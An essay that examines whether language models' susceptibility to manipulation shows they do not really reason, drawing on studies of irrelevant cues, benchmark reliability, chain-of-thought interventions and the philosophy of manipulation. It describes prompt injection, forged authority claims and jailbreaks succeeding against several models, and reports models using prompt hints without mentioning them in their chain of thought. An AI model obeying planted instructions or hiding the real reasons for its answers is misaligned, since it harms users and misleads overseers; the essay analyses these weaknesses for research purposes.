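1. Anything that really reasons ignores cues that have no bearing on the question.
2. Cues of this kind change language models' answers.
3. Language models therefore don't really reason, but imitate the reasoning in their training data.
4. This is why they are easy to manipulate.

The best-known evidence that irrelevant cues change models' answers comes from mathematics. In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* tested models on school word problems after changing the names and numbers, or adding a sentence that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. The models made more mistakes, and the paper suggested that they were reproducing steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Those models are now out of date, but in 2025 *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reported a similar weakness in reasoning models, which made more errors when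 a maths problem came with an unrelated remark, such as trivia about cats.

This evidence is easier to interpret than most evidence from jailbreaks. A model that answers a disguised harmful request may have misjudged an unclear rule, but a remark about cats' habits plainly doesn't change the answer to a math problem.

Even if models didn't reason, that alone would not explain why people can manipulate them, because a pocket calculator doesn't reason and flattering it doesn't change its answers.

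### Missing judgement

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give a more careful account in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). They ask why a drive-through worker would refuse a customer who asked for a burger and the contents of the cash drawer. The worker weighs what the customer says against who is asking and what is normal in the job. The worker also stops to think when something feels wrong, which Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex". They argue that a language model reduces all this context to similarities between pieces of text, and that its training makes it more likely to please the user than to admit doubt or ask a manager.

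This describes many prompt injections well, but it is not quite the imitation argument. Schneier and Raghavan write that recognising context can't be reduced to "the one type of reasoning that LLMs currently excel at", so they accept that models reason in one way but argue that models lack another kind of judgement. They also say that overconfidence and eagerness to please are training choices, and that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in how language models work.

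Results since their essay appeared in January 2026 suggest that training strongly affects how easily a model can be manipulated. OpenAI, for example, has trained its newer models to be far more resistant to planted instructions. A defender of the imitation argument could reply that such training only teaches a model to recognise attacks. But if so, a model can become much harder to manipulate without reasoning any better. That is difficult to reconcile with the claim that it was easy to manipulate because it could not reason.

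### Problems nobody had solved

There is no agreed test for genuine reasoning. People commonly ask whether a system can solve new problems, whether its answers stay the same when only irrelevant details change, and whether its reasoning produces its answers.

Models can now solve new problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. One is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, because no proof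 existed.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude would have succeeded alone, but a crucial suggestion on an unsolved problem is hard to explain as repetition of a remembered solution.

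Even if Claude only combined familiar steps in a new way, mathematicians do that too. If that counts as imitation, then so does much of human reasoning, and the argument no longer shows that models lack something humans have.

Claude models could still be manipulated in the same period. Planted instructions had a high success rate against Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks. Being good at proofs evidently does not make a model good at judging who wrote an instruction.

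### The same question asked another way

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions reliably. It gave 18 models 544 questions in groups of four. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

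The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers each of the four questions in a group correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. The table gives results for four of the models at their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | One try | All 16 | All 16, maths and symbols | All 16, vision |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
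| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

The five best models averaged about 97% on one try and 85.8% on all 16 tries. Some drop is inevitable, since even a small error rate adds up over 16 answers. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 16 right would be 0.97^16, or about 61%. The models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

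Small changes to a question still affected whether models answered correctly. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group of four questions, it usually got only one wrong. The imitation argument predicts this pattern, but the causes of the errors fit it less well. Kelly and colleagues had another model classify the wrong answers, and it attributed about 73% to misreading an image. A model that miscounts the mugs may still reason correctly from the wrong number. Imitation would most clearly produce two other kinds of mistake, accepting a false premise and answering the familiar version of an altered question, such as a well-known riddle with one condition changed. Together, these accounted for only 8% of wrong answers.

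More thinking helped where the answer could be worked out in words or symbols. On the maths and symbol tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 answers rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. On vision tasks, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Other models gained much less from extra effort, and Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall.

The best models therefore come close to this standard on symbolic tasks, but not on images. The test probably understates their everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. But it didn't include distracting sentences or a user who pushes for a wrong answer, so it can't show whether these models would now ignore a remark about cats.

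### Changing the chain and watching the answer

A model could give stable, correct answers without getting them from its chain of thought. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in the chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues found that models sometimes settle on an answer long before their chain of thought appears to reach one. Qwen3-32B also sometimes gave a wrong answer after a correct chain of thought.

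Changing a model's chain of thought is one way to test whether the chain matters. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open-weight reasoning models, using 600 maths problems that all nine could solve. They cut off a model's correct chain at a chosen point, altered it in one of seven ways, and let the model continue eight times. The table shows how often a majority of the eight continuations reached the right answer for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

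| Change to the chain | After 10% of the chain | After 90% |
|--|--|--|
| Correct step written by another model | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Wrong step | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| False mathematical fact | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Random characters | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| Start of a chain on another topic | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Same reasoning in different words | 81.3% | 96.9% |

Recovery from a wrong step could mean that the model detected the error or that it wasn't using the chain. The second explanation is unlikely because rewording the chain made a difference, as the last row shows. The models also often responded to the changes directly. For example, after a false claim about two-digit numbers, this model wrote that the claim was not quite right and returned to the conditions in the problem.

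But rewording, an irrelevant change, did more damage than a false statement, much as we would expect if the imitation argument were right. Faulty rewording may explain part of the roughly 18-point gap between rewording a chain and adding a correct step, but probably not all of it. When von Recum and colleagues had another model check 100 of the reworded maths chains, it judged 7 not equivalent to the originals.

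The researchers attribute the damage mainly to the models expressing less doubt. Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and the rewording removed many of them. About 15% of the sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after rewording. The models continued in the more confident style, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's chains became about 62% shorter. On this account, rewording does damage because it leads the model to check its reasoning less.

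These expressions of doubt look somewhat like the interruption reflex that Schneier and Raghavan find missing. To test their effect, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after each change to the reasoning chain on a set of logic problems. For early changes, this raised the share of problems solved by 20.5 percentage points when the change was the start of an unrelated chain, but by only 3 points when it was a rewording. Prompting a model to doubt seems to help most when its reasoning has gone off topic.

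Other results are more favourable to the imitation argument, because the models could correct a mistake but had trouble ignoring irrelevant text. When the interruption came late in the reasoning chain, QwQ-32B recovered on 98.3% of maths problems after a false fact but on only 76.5% after a paragraph from Wikipedia. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered on 48.7% after the opening of an unrelated chain.

More capable models withstood repeated errors better. On logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between them. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five, while QwQ-32B's fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%. This is not a reason to expect the same resistance to an attacker, because each of these problems had a definite answer that the model could already find. Forged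 reasoning about whose instructions to follow nearly always worked on GPT-5.1.

A model whose chain of thought doesn't affect its answer might still be reasoning in its internal activity. Evidence that the chain is unfaithful is a good reason to distrust the model's explanation of its answer, but a weaker reason to conclude that it didn't reason.

### People are manipulated too

People can reason and still be swayed by irrelevant cues. Schneier and Raghavan describe a man who called fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, pretended to be a police officer, and convinced managers to strip-search employees. The managers could reason even though he manipulated them.

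People also make simpler mistakes of the kind that critics cite as evidence that models do not reason. In Kelly and colleagues' study, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. On the questions in the final test, people working without a calculator or other tools were right 90.8% of the time at the first attempt. This figure is inflated, because the researchers had removed any question that more than one of the four people got wrong. Nobody measured how often a person would get 16 answers in a row right.

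People's answers are not very stable over time either. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) compared people's answers on a reasoning test with their answers when they took it again. The average distance between two people's answers was 11.5 units, and the distance between one person's first and second answers was about 9.0, only a fifth less. Psychologists including Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and Dan Kahan have also studied whether more reflective people are better at resisting falsehoods, and the evidence is mixed.

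If real reasoning requires ignoring every irrelevant cue, as a strict version of the imitation argument would have it, then people don't really reason either. Many models meet the weaker standard of ignoring most irrelevant cues, at least in mathematics.

A defender can retreat to a claim about degree, which is that models fall for tricks that would not fool a child. Probability theory shows why this is a better argument. After someone learns that a system can be manipulated, the odds that it reasons become

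new odds = old odds × (chance that a reasoner can be manipulated ÷ chance that a non-reasoner can be)

Suppose a system is equally likely to reason or not, and that 90% of systems that reason can be manipulated, compared with 100% of those that don't. Finding that the system can be manipulated then lowers the probability that it reasons only from 50% to 47%. Suppose instead that it falls for a childish trick that works on 20% of systems that reason and 80% of those that don't. The probability then drops from 50% to 20%.

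The numbers are invented, and the second pair is hard to defend for current models. Meincke and colleagues found that flattery and claims of authority still work on some of them, but similar cues work on adults. The argument from degree would also imply that some models reason while others of similar ability do not. For example, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are far easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but differences in safety training and added safeguards are a much more likely explanation.

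The comparison with people has limits too. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Human mistakes therefore show only that a system can make such mistakes and still reason, not that models reason as people do.

### Why manipulation may require a reasoner

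Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes three main kinds of account, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

The imitation argument fits best with the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest cases of this are imagined versions of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without thinking about it. An attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request may work on a model in a similar way, since the string offers nothing that looks like a reason.

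Many kinds of manipulation depend on the victim's reasoning. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation uses a person's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. For example, a swindler who forges a bank letter relies on the victim to read it and draw the obvious conclusion, so the letter wouldn't fool someone who couldn't follow it.

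On views like Renzo's, only something that can respond to reasons can be manipulated. Holding a match under a thermostat makes it turn off the heating, but no bad argument has fooled it. If language models were like thermostats, an attacker would be operating them rather than manipulating them in this sense, and the word "manipulate" in the last step of the imitation argument would have a looser meaning.

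Researchers' use of the word "manipulated" doesn't show that models reason, because the working definition of manipulation in the experiments is broad enough to include a meaningless string. But the philosophical accounts do show that a successful attack may depend on an ability to reason. A model that accepts a forged claim of authority has to connect the claim with a rule about whom to obey, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that thinking can make this mistake more likely.

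Models that recognise a bad request and carry it out anyway have a human counterpart in akrasia, the philosophical term for acting against one's own better judgement. Robert Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works by causing akrasia, as when someone gives in to nagging while still believing that they should refuse. People don't usually conclude that such a person can't reason. The comparison is loose, because it is unclear whether a model has a better judgement to act against, but it shows that acting against a judgement doesn't prove the judgement was fake.

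### What a changed answer does show

Being easy to manipulate therefore does not show that a model doesn't reason. But if researchers add an irrelevant cue to a question, change nothing else, and find that the model's answer reliably changes, then good reasons did not fully determine that answer. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a drug because a salesman bought lunch can still diagnose illness, but we have reason to doubt that particular prescription.

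Even this inference needs a careful experiment. A single answer may change by chance, so researchers have to compare many answers with and without the cue. The cue also has to be irrelevant to the question. Praise for the model would qualify, but a user's claim to be a pharmacist might reasonably change an answer about medicines.

When a cue passes both tests, the model's written reasoning is poor evidence of why it gave its answer, even if the reasoning looks sensible. Reasoning that never mentions the cue leaves out part of the cause, and reasoning that treats the cue as a reason for the answer is faulty.
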